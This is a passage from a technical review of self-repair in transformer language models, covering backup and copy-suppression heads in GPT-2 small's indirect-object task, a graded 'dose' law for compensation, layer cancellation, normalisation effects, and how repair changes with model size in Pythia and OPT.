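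The backup heads also seem to respond to a different signal. McDougall and colleagues intervened on the name movers and passed only part of the resulting change in the stream to the later heads' queries. Leaving out the part along Mary's unembedding direction made little difference to most backup heads, so they must depend mainly on something else that the name movers write. That would fit Rushing and Nanda's suggestion that a head that has moved a name also leaves a signal that the task is complete. Even the negative heads respond only partly to Mary's unembedding direction, so copy suppression as described for ordinary text does not fully explain their behaviour in IOI.

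Researchers have not settled why a model would learn to suppress its own predictions, but the suppression does seem useful. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 was enough to turn GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' guess that negative heads hedge the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues point out that the effect on confidence may be incidental and the heads may instead form to correct crude copying by earlier layers. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker cases in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

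One copy-suppression head can compensate for the loss of another. Head 11.10 suppresses a token more when head 10.7 is removed, because 10.7 has not already lowered that token's score.

### A scale for the strength of an intervention

Ahmad and colleagues extend this idea from a few negative heads to compensation in general. A deletion gives only two readings of a later component, one before and one after, which is not enough to tell whether the component switches on when a signal is lost or responds in proportion to the signal throughout. They therefore change the signal by degrees.

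The method needs pairs of prompts with opposite answers. Let $a(x)$ be the activation of the component under study, which they call the core, on prompt $x$, and let $a(x')$ be its activation on the partner prompt $x'$. The midpoint and the contrast are

$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x),$$

and setting the core to any value $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta} .$$

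A dose of $+1$ leaves the core unchanged, a dose of $0$ moves it to the midpoint, where it does not distinguish the two answers, and a dose of $-1$ replaces it with its partner's value.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$, and setting the neuron to zero is a dose of

$$\lambda(0) = \frac{2(4 - 0)}{-4} = -2 .$$

Zero ablation has not removed the signal here, because the neuron's neutral value is 4. A value of 2 already indicates a false statement, and 0 is twice as far from neutral in the same direction. Setting the same neuron to zero on the false statement makes $\Delta$ $+4$ and the dose $+2$, which is twice the normal signal. Zeroing the neuron therefore pushes the model towards "false" on both prompts, but damages the right answer only on the true statement.

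Ahmad and colleagues claim that a later component $r$ contributes

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal. The slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the core's signal changes that contribution. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay because its contribution falls along with the core's signal.

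A counterweight with an own effect of 0.5 and a slope of $-1$ gives these values on the true statement:

| Value of the core | Dose | Contribution of the counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (intact) | +1 | −0.5 |
| 4 (midpoint) | 0 | +0.5 |
| 2 (partner's value) | −1 | +1.5 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2.5 |

The component's slope is the same throughout, but an experimenter who sees only the intact model and the zero ablation finds that it opposed the answer by 0.5 and now supports it by 2.5, so it appears to have switched on to replace the core. In real models the response flattens beyond $-1$, so the value of 2.5 would be lower.

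If the counterweight's own effect were 1 instead of 0.5, it would contribute exactly 0 on the intact run and look like a dormant backup. So a negative slope means only that a component contributes less when the core contributes more, and the component need not lower the right answer's score in the intact model.

### The true/false experiments

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on four instruction-tuned models of seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured success as the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one. They used only pairs that the model already answered correctly, between 478 and 598 per model.

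The units in these experiments are smaller than heads. A "direction" is a single MLP neuron, or a comparable slice of an attention head or MLP layer, that writes one fixed vector into the residual stream at varying strength. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions from the weights alone, picking those that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "false", "wrong" or "fake". In each model, one or two neurons formed the core. Replacing the core's activation with its partner's removed 53 to 57% of the model's verdict margin.

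To measure one later direction, they replaced its activation, with the core set to a chosen dose, with its activation on the partner prompt, where the core had received a mirror-image dose. The resulting drop in the margin is the direction's contribution $E_r$. Unlike direct contribution, $E_r$ includes effects that pass through later components.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues describe the 68 as following the law, but their test shows only that the directions respond to the core, not that the response is linear. The high share of counterweights also depends on how they selected the directions, as they acknowledge.

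One Gemma neuron, which promotes the word "wrong", lowered the margin by 2.1 logits in the intact model, summed over the true and false statements, and raised it by 1.1 when the core was fully reversed. A Qwen neuron that suppresses "false" went from $-5.7$ to $-1.0$, so it still opposed the right verdict at full reversal. It supported that verdict only at larger doses, where the core had values that no ordinary prompt produces. Within the natural range, it compensated only by opposing the right verdict less.

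Ahmad and colleagues found evidence for a straight line by fitting each one at doses of $+1$, 0 and $-1$ and only then running the experiment at $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. At these held-out doses, the typical error was 9% of the direction's full range of response, and the lines explained 65% of the variation in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Llama and Qwen.

This is good evidence against a sharp threshold shared by all prompts, but weaker evidence for the exact form of the law. Interpolating between neighbouring measured points predicted the held-back doses better than the fitted line did, so the true responses curve a little. The points are also averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, so a direction that switched on abruptly at a different dose for each prompt could produce a similar gentle slope.

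The slopes are also related to the trained weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the weights through which each later direction reads the stream. The better the two aligned, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer, the steeper the slope tended to be. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The intervention does not change these weights, so they should not predict the size of the compensation if it were an artefact of the intervention.

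However, the alignment has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also tracks how much a direction matters in the intact model about as well as it tracks the slope. The response was also present in the base versions of all four models, so instruction tuning did not create it.

### The same test on GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues then applied the method to the IOI circuit, where other researchers had already chosen the task and labelled the heads. The core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the partner prompt swapped the two names. A change in layer 9 can affect only later layers, so ten heads were left to test.

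| Head | Role | Slope | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup name mover | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | backup name mover | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | no, the response is curved |
| 11.9 | backup name mover | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | −0.018 | yes |
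| 10.6 | backup name mover | −0.012 | no, nearly flat |
| 10.1 | backup name mover | −0.004 | no, nearly flat |

The roles are those Ahmad and colleagues give, although Wang and colleagues did not name head 11.6 among their eight backups. To pass this test, a head needed a reliable slope and a response close to a straight line. Seven heads passed, and all were counterweights. The fitted lines predicted responses at the held-out doses well, and no head that the core could not reach had a reliable slope.

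Head 11.10 is an exception that supports the account. It receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7, which was free to respond. When Ahmad and colleagues treated 10.7 as part of the core and controlled its dose as well, the response of 11.10 became almost linear, with a slope of $-0.27$.

The weights that form the later heads' queries again predicted the size of the slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The key and value weights did not. This makes sense if the name movers mainly change where later heads attend, which is also how copy suppression works.

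"Released opposition" describes head 10.7 literally, because the head lowers Mary's score on an intact run and lowers it less when the name movers weaken. Its slope is seven times the next largest and makes up about 70% of the total across the seven heads.

The description fits the other six heads less well. The table of results gives their slopes but not their contributions in the intact model, and other evidence suggests that several of them support the correct name, Mary. Head 10.0 is one of the three main name movers, and Gong and colleagues found that the eight known backups together contributed $+0.57$ logits in the intact model. A head that already supports Mary, and does so more strongly when other heads support that name less, has a negative slope, but one would also expect a partly active spare head to behave this way.

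The two nearly flat heads, 10.1 and 10.6, are another difficulty for this view. They are among the four backups that most resemble spare name movers, yet the experiment found almost no opposition in them to release. The kind of intervention may explain this. A full swap makes the core copy the wrong name, while a deletion stops it from copying any name, so a head that responds to a missing name might react only to the deletion. The result also depends on where the replacement activations come from. When Ahmad and colleagues took them from the altered model, as in the true/false experiments, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the predictions for held-back doses were less accurate.

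### Why deletion gives erratic results

If the law holds, some of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair may come from the doses. Mean ablation of the two core name movers had a typical dose close to 0, as hoped. But the dose fell outside the natural range from $-1$ to $+1$ on 40% of the prompt pairs for head 9.6, compared with 8% for head 9.9. In the true/false task, the dose from mean ablation reached a magnitude of 5.1, because calculating the dose involves dividing by $\Delta$, which is close to 0 when the core barely distinguishes the two prompts.

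Resample ablation is even less predictable. With donors drawn equally from true and false statements, about half have the same answer as the original prompt and leave the core near $+1$, while the other half reverse it to about $-1$. A counterweight with a slope of $-1$ would hardly change with donors from the first group and would gain about 2 logits with donors from the second.

Ahmad and colleagues use this to dispute Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that self-repair is too noisy to have a single explanation. They argue that a fixed slope combined with a varying dose would produce this noise. This is plausible, but they tested it on true/false verdicts and IOI, while Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text. A dose requires a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and ordinary text does not supply one. Ahmad and colleagues extend the algebra to tasks with more than two possible answers but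 have not tested the extension.

They also say that a genuine switch would count against their view. This would be a component that had no coupling to the core in the intact model and became active only after an ablation. They do not claim to have ruled out such components in other settings.

### Adjacent layers that partly cancel each other

Parts of a model also oppose each other on ordinary text, without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream with the vectors that other layers add, over about 100,000 tokens from WikiText. They measured cosine similarity, which is positive when two vectors point in similar directions, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions.

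In five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers opposed each other, with similarity averaging about $-0.2$ and reaching as low as $-0.4$. If two layers write vectors of equal size, a similarity of $-0.2$ means that the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model.

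These numbers are small but very unlikely to arise by chance. The similarity of two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, so a value of $-0.1$ is about six standard deviations below zero. Layers do not write random vectors, however. When Patrawala and colleagues allowed for the directions each layer tends to use, a typical case was about three standard deviations from what they would expect if the layers were independent.

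The opposition develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear after 21% and then grew stronger. It is also more common where the model has more context to take into account. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers opposed each other on a newline token, compared with 7.6 on the word "sustainability". Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidate pieces of information and the next removes those that do not fit.

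They also intervened on one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusts its correction roughly in proportion. The law of Ahmad and colleagues describes this kind of response, but here it occurs between whole layers. Weakening a layer would then leave the next one with less to cancel, which would offset part of the loss without any spare component.

It is unclear how much self-repair this explains. The similarity measure covers entire vectors, and the part that the next layer cancels may have little to do with the right answer. The effect is also strongest in early and middle layers, whereas Rushing and Nanda found that most of the repair of single heads happens in later layers.

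Patrawala and colleagues found no such opposition in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models, so its release cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads. They suspect that dropout prevents the opposition, since both families use dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produces backup heads. If both guesses are right, models trained with and without dropout may compensate for damage in different ways.

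### How much of the repair is normalisation

Part of the repair may come from the final normalisation rather than from spare heads or released opposition. When removing a component shrinks the residual stream, the normalisation amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. Ahmad and colleagues find that it explains at most 4.5% of the compensation in their experiments, and they reject it as an explanation.

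The clearest evidence that the effect exists comes from Pythia-160M. Its attention heads and MLP in each layer run in parallel, so a head in the last layer has no later component that could respond to its removal. Rushing and Nanda still found repair when they ablated such a head, and only the normalisation could have caused it. With zero ablation, the correct token's logit sometimes rose even though the head had been supporting it. On the tokens where another last-layer head contributed most, the residual stream shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

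Ahmad and colleagues measured the same scaling factor in three of their models. If rescaling were the whole explanation, every contribution would be multiplied by the same positive number $g$, and the change in a direction's contribution would be

$$E_r^{\text{after}} - E_r^{\text{before}} = (g - 1)\,E_r^{\text{before}} .$$

Rescaling by a positive factor cannot turn opposition into support, yet many counterweights changed sign. Amplification would also have strengthened their opposition, but it weakened. In the most favourable case, a Qwen neuron started at $-2.86$ and the factor was 0.89, so rescaling predicts a rise of $0.11 \times 2.86$, or about 0.31 logits, but the measured rise was 6.94. In six of the twelve cases examined, rescaling predicted a change in the wrong direction.

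The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the interventions differ. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with something uninformative, while Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with the opposite one. If $h$ is the residual stream and the intervention adds $\delta$ times a fixed vector $w$, the new size follows from

$$\lVert h + \delta w \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\delta\,\langle h, w \rangle + \delta^2 \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

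Removing a signal that points in the same direction as the stream makes the middle term negative, so the stream shrinks. Adding a large signal in the opposite direction makes the last term large enough that the stream ends up at least as large as before. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling matters for deletions and say that their bound does not cover deletions.

The percentages also measure different things. Rushing and Nanda measure how much of the repair in the model's output comes from rescaling, which acts there on the sum of everything in the stream. A factor of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10, which is a sizeable share if the missing head had contributed 0.5. Ahmad and colleagues ask why one direction changed, and the same factor takes a contribution of $-0.5$ only to $-0.51$. Rescaling can therefore supply a good part of the repair after a deletion and still explain almost nothing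 about why a counterweight changes.

The part of the repair that comes from a change in the scaling factor occurs even if every remaining head produces the same output as before, so it is best set aside in the dispute over spare heads and released opposition. Holding the scaling factor at its value from the intact run removes this part, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend that control for any experiment that deletes a component.

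## Recruited or released: the evidence that separates the two accounts

Both accounts predict that some later heads contribute more once the name movers are removed, so the increase alone does not distinguish them. They differ on what those heads were doing beforehand, and on whether the increase begins at some threshold or grows with the loss of signal from the start.

### What each account predicts

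Suppose that three later heads each gain 0.6 logits of contribution when the primary signal, the one that the name movers write, disappears. In this invented example, the signal fades in quarters:

| Primary signal left | Switched spare | Graded spare | Standing opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | +0.10 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0 | +0.25 | −0.45 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| 25% | +0.60 | +0.55 | −0.15 |
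| 0% | +0.60 | +0.70 | 0 |

An experimenter who deletes the name movers sees only the first and last rows, between which all three heads gain the same amount. The rows in between distinguish only the switched spare, which does nothing until more than half of the signal has gone. The other two heads both gain 0.15 logits for each quarter of the signal lost. Both have a slope of −0.6 and count as counterweights under the straight-line law that Ahmad and colleagues fit to such responses, so a negative slope alone is not enough to decide between the accounts.

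The graded spare and the opponent differ only in the first row. On the intact run, the graded spare already helps the right answer a little, while the opponent harms it. A real head can also combine release and recruitment. If its contribution goes from −0.3 to +0.3 logits, it has released 0.3 logits of opposition and supplied 0.3 logits of new support.

### The heads that both groups measured

The IOI heads of GPT-2 small allow a comparison because Gong and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues both gradually weakened the name movers there. At each step, Gong and colleagues also removed backup heads and measured the further drop in the logit difference. With the name movers intact, removing a backup head lowered the logit difference by 0.047 logits on average. This drop grew to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 as the name movers' output fell to three quarters, a half, a quarter and zero. It grew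 by almost the same amount each time, so there is no sign of a threshold. Removing random heads instead never lowered the logit difference on average.

The sizes roughly agree as well. The average drop caused by removing a backup grew by 0.057 logits between full signal and none. The six documented backups that Ahmad and colleagues could test have an average slope of −0.044, which means a rise of 0.044 logits over the same range. The match is loose because one group zeroed three name movers and the other exchanged the outputs of two. Still, the two groups may well have measured much the same response and given it different names. Both also averaged over many prompts, which could hide abrupt switches on individual prompts.

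The starting values suggest that most of these heads are recruited. If a backup head opposed the answer in the intact model, removing it should raise the logit difference, but removing a backup lowered it. The backups' combined direct contribution on the intact run was also positive, and McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads do not strongly oppose the answer while the name movers are in place. Head 10.7, which strongly opposes the answer, is the clear case of release.

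This division partly reflects how the heads were chosen. Wang and colleagues picked the eight backups by how strongly they supported the answer after the removal, which ruled out any head that had opposed the answer and whose effect then only fell to zero. Conditional co-ablation gives such a head a negative score. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by the change in their direct contribution, which does not penalize these heads. That ranking identified the documented backups slightly better than conditional co-ablation did, with an AUC of 0.971 against 0.941, but its top eight repeatedly included head 10.7.

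The results for head 10.6 are harder to reconcile. When Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers, its direct contribution rose from +0.07 to +0.21 logits, as expected of a backup head. But Ahmad and colleagues found that it hardly responded.

Part of the gap may come from the measures, because the slopes are based on total effects, which include the responses of later heads. If head 10.6 writes more of "Mary", the negative head 11.10 can suppress more of it, so 10.6's total effect can rise less than its direct effect.

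Exchanging the names also differs from deleting the name movers in that it always leaves a name in the output, so head 10.6 may have had no loss to compensate for.

### An account in which the repair adds up

Gupta and colleagues measured released suppression and other compensation in the same runs. They divided a model's components into three groups. The first, $T$, contains the retrieval heads they damaged, which fetch the answer name as the name movers do in GPT-2 small. The second, $CS$, contains copy-suppression heads, which they identified from the weights. The third, $O$, contains every other head and all the MLP layers.

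Let $m$ be the logit difference, $a_i$ the direct contribution of component $i$, and $\Delta$ the change from the intact run to the damaged one. The five quantities in the account are

$$D = -\sum_{i \in T} \Delta a_i, \qquad R = \sum_{i \in CS} \Delta a_i, \qquad B = \sum_{i \in O} \Delta a_i,$$

$$N = \Delta\Big(m - \sum_i a_i\Big), \qquad H = -\Delta m .$$

$D$ is the deficit, the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose. $R$ is the release, the amount by which the copy-suppression heads oppose the answer less. $B$ is the backup response, the net change in everything else. $N$ is the part of the change that the contributions leave out because they use the intact run's normalisation scale. $H$ is the harm, the fall in the logit difference at the output. Since $\Delta m$ is the sum of all the changes, $-D + R + B + N$, it follows that

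$$H = D - R - B - N .$$

If the damaged heads lose 1 logit, but the copy-suppression heads oppose the answer by 0.3 less, other components add 0.4 and normalisation adds 0.1, then the output falls by only 0.2. The total repair is $D - H = 1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. The equation is true by construction, so experiments can measure the size of its terms but cannot refute it.

The release $R$ normally can't exceed the standing suppression $S = -\sum_{i \in CS} a_i$, which is how much the copy-suppression heads oppose the answer on the intact run. When that opposition is gone, $R = S$. $R can rise further only if the heads begin to support the answer.

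In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the standing suppression was 0.41 logits, about 9% of the intact logit difference. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed the ten retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions, the rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, more than three quarters of the standing suppression, while other components contributed 0.51 and normalisation 0.14. With twenty or more heads removed, the other components contributed at least twice as much as release did. Even when the most heads were removed, the model still favoured the right name on average, although without compensation it would have favoured the wrong one.

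Both processes therefore occur in GPT-2 XL, and neither account is complete for it. It is less certain how much of the 0.51 is recruitment. $B$ includes the retrieval heads left in place, but also any MLP layer that had been lowering the answer's score and now lowers it less, as Rushing and Nanda found some MLP neurons do. $B$ can therefore contain recruitment as well as release beyond the one known kind that $R$ measures.

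### Cutting a single path

A more targeted experiment suggests that the two kinds of head respond to different things. Deleting a retrieval head removes its output for the whole network. In Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues instead removed that output only from the inputs of selected later heads.

The copy-suppression heads opposed the answer less after this cut, so they respond directly to the retrieval heads' output. The backup heads' contribution rose after a full deletion, but barely changed or fell slightly when they lost only their direct input. They must therefore be responding to some wider change in the computation, perhaps through a component in between.

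This counts against a simple version of the release account, in which every compensating head reads the primary signal and counteracts it. It does not rule out a standing connection through intermediate heads. The total effects that Ahmad and colleagues measure include indirect routes, such as the one that reaches head 11.10 through head 10.7.

### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues then asked whether the balance changes with model size. They used six Pythia models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Deleting ten heads damages some of these models more than others, so they compared the models at an equal deficit, which they estimated by interpolating between deletions of different numbers of heads.

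At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the 410M model restored about 0.55 and ended slightly better than before the damage, while the 12B model restored only about 0.12, leaving a loss of about 0.38. Released suppression made up for 73% of the deficit in the 410M model and little more than 10% in the 12B model. The 410M model had more standing suppression to release, about 1.1 logits (25% of its intact logit difference) compared with 0.2 logits (5%) in the 12B model.

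A second experiment set the strength of the damage on one group of prompts and measured its effects on 2,000 new ones. This table gives each term in logits, with $B$ split into heads and MLP layers:

| Pythia model | Deficit | Released suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
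| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The decline in repair came mostly in one step, between 1.4B and 2.8B. The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, while the three larger ones repaired between a third and a half. The source of the repair also changed. At 410M, it was mostly released suppression. At 1B and 1.4B, almost nothing was released, and other heads accounted for nearly all of the repair. The drop between 1.4B and 2.8B came entirely from those other heads, whose response fell from 0.75 to 0.09 logits, while release rose slightly. So the fall in standing suppression explains why 12B releases less than 410M, but not why repair dropped between 1.4B and 2.8B.

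Gupta and colleagues hypothesise that the suppression occurs because small models favour the answer too strongly partway through and later heads correct this, while large models need less correction. They applied the final unembedding after each layer (the logit lens) to see which name the model favoured at that point. In the four smaller models, the average logit difference rose above its final value and then fell back, whereas in the two largest it peaked at the output.

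Measurements during training fit this idea only loosely. In four of the models, standing suppression roughly tracked the size of the overshoot across checkpoints, but no one intervened on either. The overshoot also depends on the measure used. When Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of the wrong name, the average score peaked at the final layer in all six models.

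### Protective heads that remain

Other heads can still reduce the harm even when their net response is small. For each model, Gupta and colleagues chose the smallest set of heads that covered 90% of the positive response, then froze those heads at their intact outputs, as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. Freezing increased the harm in every model, by 0.10 to 0.84 logits.

In the 12B model, the increase was 0.30 logits, although the heads' net response had been only 0.07. Helpful and harmful changes may be cancelling each other out. Covering the positive response took one head at 1B but 34 at 12B, which makes more cancellation possible in the larger model. Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested whether cancellation explains the difference between small and large models.

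In the 1B model, release and recruitment can hide each other. One head supplied at least 90% of the model's positive response, yet freezing it raised the harm by only 0.10 logits. Freezing the two copy-suppression heads as well raised the harm by a further 0.94 logits, to slightly more than the deficit. Most likely, the responding head normally replaces the missing signal, so the copy-suppression heads still have something to suppress and release nothing. When the responding head is frozen, they suppress less, which makes up most of the difference. A measured release of zero therefore does not show that a model has no suppression to release.

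### Other model families and compression

Results from OPT, a family of models from Meta, partly support the size trend. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the share left after release grew across four models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. In the largest, the copy-suppression heads opposed the answer slightly more after the damage. But that model still repaired a substantial part of the damage in the wider series of deletions. Llama 3.1 8B showed both released suppression and a response from other components, but a single model cannot show an effect of size.

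Gupta and colleagues also damaged heads by quantization, which stores weights as low-precision numbers to save memory. They rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, with the rounding tuned to keep the error small, and chose the number of heads that brought the deficit closest to 0.5 logits. The heads kept working but contributed less. The share of the deficit that reached the output was:

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
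|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 55% (410M) | 91% (12B) |
| OPT | 41% (125M) | 98% (6.7B) |

The Pythia models in between did not follow a smooth trend, and two of them never reached the intended deficit, even with 40 heads rounded in one and 170 in the other. The 410M model also repaired less of the loss after rounding than after deletion, when it repaired all of it. The response evidently depends on more than the amount of lost contribution.

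Pruning, which removes heads, gave a less consistent result. Gupta and colleagues removed half of the eligible heads in each Pythia model. When they searched for unlucky selections that included many of the top retrieval heads, repair shrank as model size increased but stayed positive. With ordinary random selections, repair varied around zero and showed no trend. Pruning can remove the heads that would have compensated along with those that needed compensation. All of these tests left the copy-suppression heads in place, which real compression would not do.

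### What this implies for redundancy

On this task, larger models don't tolerate damage better than smaller ones. A compression method that barely affects a small Pythia model could harm a large one's performance much more, even if it weakens the retrieval heads equally in both. The same result helps interpretability researchers slightly, because deleting a head from the 12B model reveals more of what the head contributed than it would in a smaller model.

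Larger models may also be more redundant in the sense of having more heads that do the same job. Using the same attention test, Gupta and colleagues counted 98 retrieval heads in the 410M model and 389 in the 12B model, but only 27 in the 1B model. Having more retrieval heads does not necessarily mean that a model compensates more.

This evidence comes from one retrieval task with 30 sentence templates and one trained model at each size. The 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues tested compensated for most of the loss of a middle layer. They used a different task and measure, so their results do not directly contradict these, but they make it unsafe to assume that large models generally repair little.

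Settling the remaining dispute over GPT-2 small requires an experiment that combines the two groups' methods. It would weaken all three name movers in small steps, once by fading their output towards a neutral value that copies no name and once by exchanging the names. At every step, including the intact run, it would record each later head's direct contribution and total effect on each prompt, with the normalisation scale held fixed. A switched spare would show a jump on individual prompts even if the average looked smooth. A graded spare would start at or above zero and rise, while an opponent would start below zero. Repeating the steps with the other responding heads frozen would show which heads react to the name movers and which react only to each other.

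## The claim that obfuscated inputs push work from early heads to late ones

The experiments so far damaged one trained model and compared each head with itself before and after the damage. Florencio and Barton's claim is about two separately trained models, one of which was trained on text altered by the token re-encoding described earlier. They report that the re-encoding makes early heads less effective and that later heads take over part of the early heads' work.

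Such codes are a faster alternative to cryptography, which keeps users' text private but slows a model down badly. Florencio and Barton asked whether interpretability tools still work on a model that reads scrambled input.

### The two models

The single fixed shuffle is a simplified form of an earlier protocol, PermLLM, which draws a new secret permutation for every pass through the model and combines it with cryptography. The tokenizer still splits text exactly as GPT-2's does.

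The new model was trained from scratch on 10 billion coded tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The comparison model was the standard GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had trained on 40 GB of text from pages linked on Reddit. The two models therefore differ in their training text, random starting weights and length of training, as well as in whether the text was coded.

Florencio and Barton used HellaSwag, a commonsense test with four options per question, to decide when to stop training. They took the standard model's score of 29.55% as their reference point; guessing would give 25%. A similar score on this test is weak evidence that the two models are equally good at other tasks.

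The task was IOI, tested on eight prompts made from four sentences, each in two versions so that each name was the answer once, whereas Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts from 15 templates.

### The patching results

Florencio and Barton copied activations between runs with different answers, first for the whole residual stream, then for the attention and MLP layers, and finally for single heads.

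| What they patched | Standard GPT-2 small | Model trained on coded text |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The decisive information moves from the second subject mention to the final word between layers 6 and 8, and later layers change little | The path is the same but more diffuse, and layers 9 to 11 go on changing the stream |
| Attention layers | Layers up to 7 matter at the second subject mention, layers 8 and 9 at the final word | Layers 8 to 10 matter more, with negative effects at the final word and positive ones at the second subject mention |
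| MLP layers | Only the first matters | Only the first matters |
| Single heads | 9.6 and 9.9 help, 10.7 and 11.10 harm | 9.6 and 9.9 no longer help consistently, and more heads do harm, especially in late layers |

They conclude from the attention-layer results that the roles have reversed, with later heads now contributing positively and earlier ones negatively. Their explanation is that the second mention of the subject is harder to interpret in the code, so the early heads encode it less well and the later heads must refine the information as well as move it to the final word.

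The results do not closely fit this claim. If late heads had taken over the work, patching them should help more than before. But the late attention layers had negative effects at the final word, where the model gives its answer, and the single-head results show more harmful heads in the late layers.

The continued activity in layers 9 to 11 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because those layers are active in the standard model too. Florencio and Barton found that layer 9 contributes more to the standard model's logit difference than any other layer. Patching the stream just before layer 9 restores the answer because the stream already carries the S-inhibition heads' signal, which the name movers then act on. If patching has its full effect only later in the new model, some of the signal probably reaches the final word a layer or two later. Part of the circuit would then sit in later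 layers, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model does more computation.

Some of the diffuseness could be noise. The patching scores are relative changes in the logit difference, so if the new model separates the two names less clearly, the same fluctuation produces a larger score. A fluctuation of 0.3 logits is 5% of a gap of 6 but 30% of a gap of 1. The scores are also averaged over only four sentences, so one odd sentence has a quarter of the weight.

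### An earlier statement that the heads behave alike

Before the patching experiments, Florencio and Barton compared the direct contributions of heads and layers in the two models and reported no visible difference. They write that the same heads dominate in both models and that only the activations of individual neurons differ.

Both findings could be true of the early heads, which act through other heads and so contribute little directly. They are harder to reconcile for heads 9.6 and 9.9, which contribute directly to the answer. If these heads contribute as much in the new model as in the old one, patching them should have a similar effect, unless later heads compensate.

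It would also be surprising if the same heads dominated both models. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary. The architecture doesn't distinguish head 6 from head 5 before training, so there is no reason to expect a separately trained model to have the same function in the same position.

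Suppose the new model did develop two name movers in layer 9 and one negative name mover in each of layers 10 and 11. There are 66 ways to choose two heads from twelve, and twelve possible places for each of the other two. The chance that all four would have the same numbers as in GPT-2 small is

$$\frac{1}{66} \times \frac{1}{12} \times \frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{9{,}504} .$$

Florencio and Barton may have meant that both models have heads with similar roles. If they meant the same numbered heads, one would want to check that the two sets of measurements came from independently trained models. One would expect the later finding, that heads 9.6 and 9.9 lose their clear role, in any newly trained model, with or without a code.

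### Why renumbering tokens makes no difference to training

The code itself could not have caused the shift, for a reason that a vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show:

| Token | Plain number | Coded number | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| John | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| gave | 2 | 1 | (1, 1) |

The text "John gave" is 1, 2 in plain numbers and 0, 1 in code. If the embedding table's rows are reordered to match the code, both versions give the first layer the same two vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1). The numbers are used only to look up rows, and no later layer receives them.

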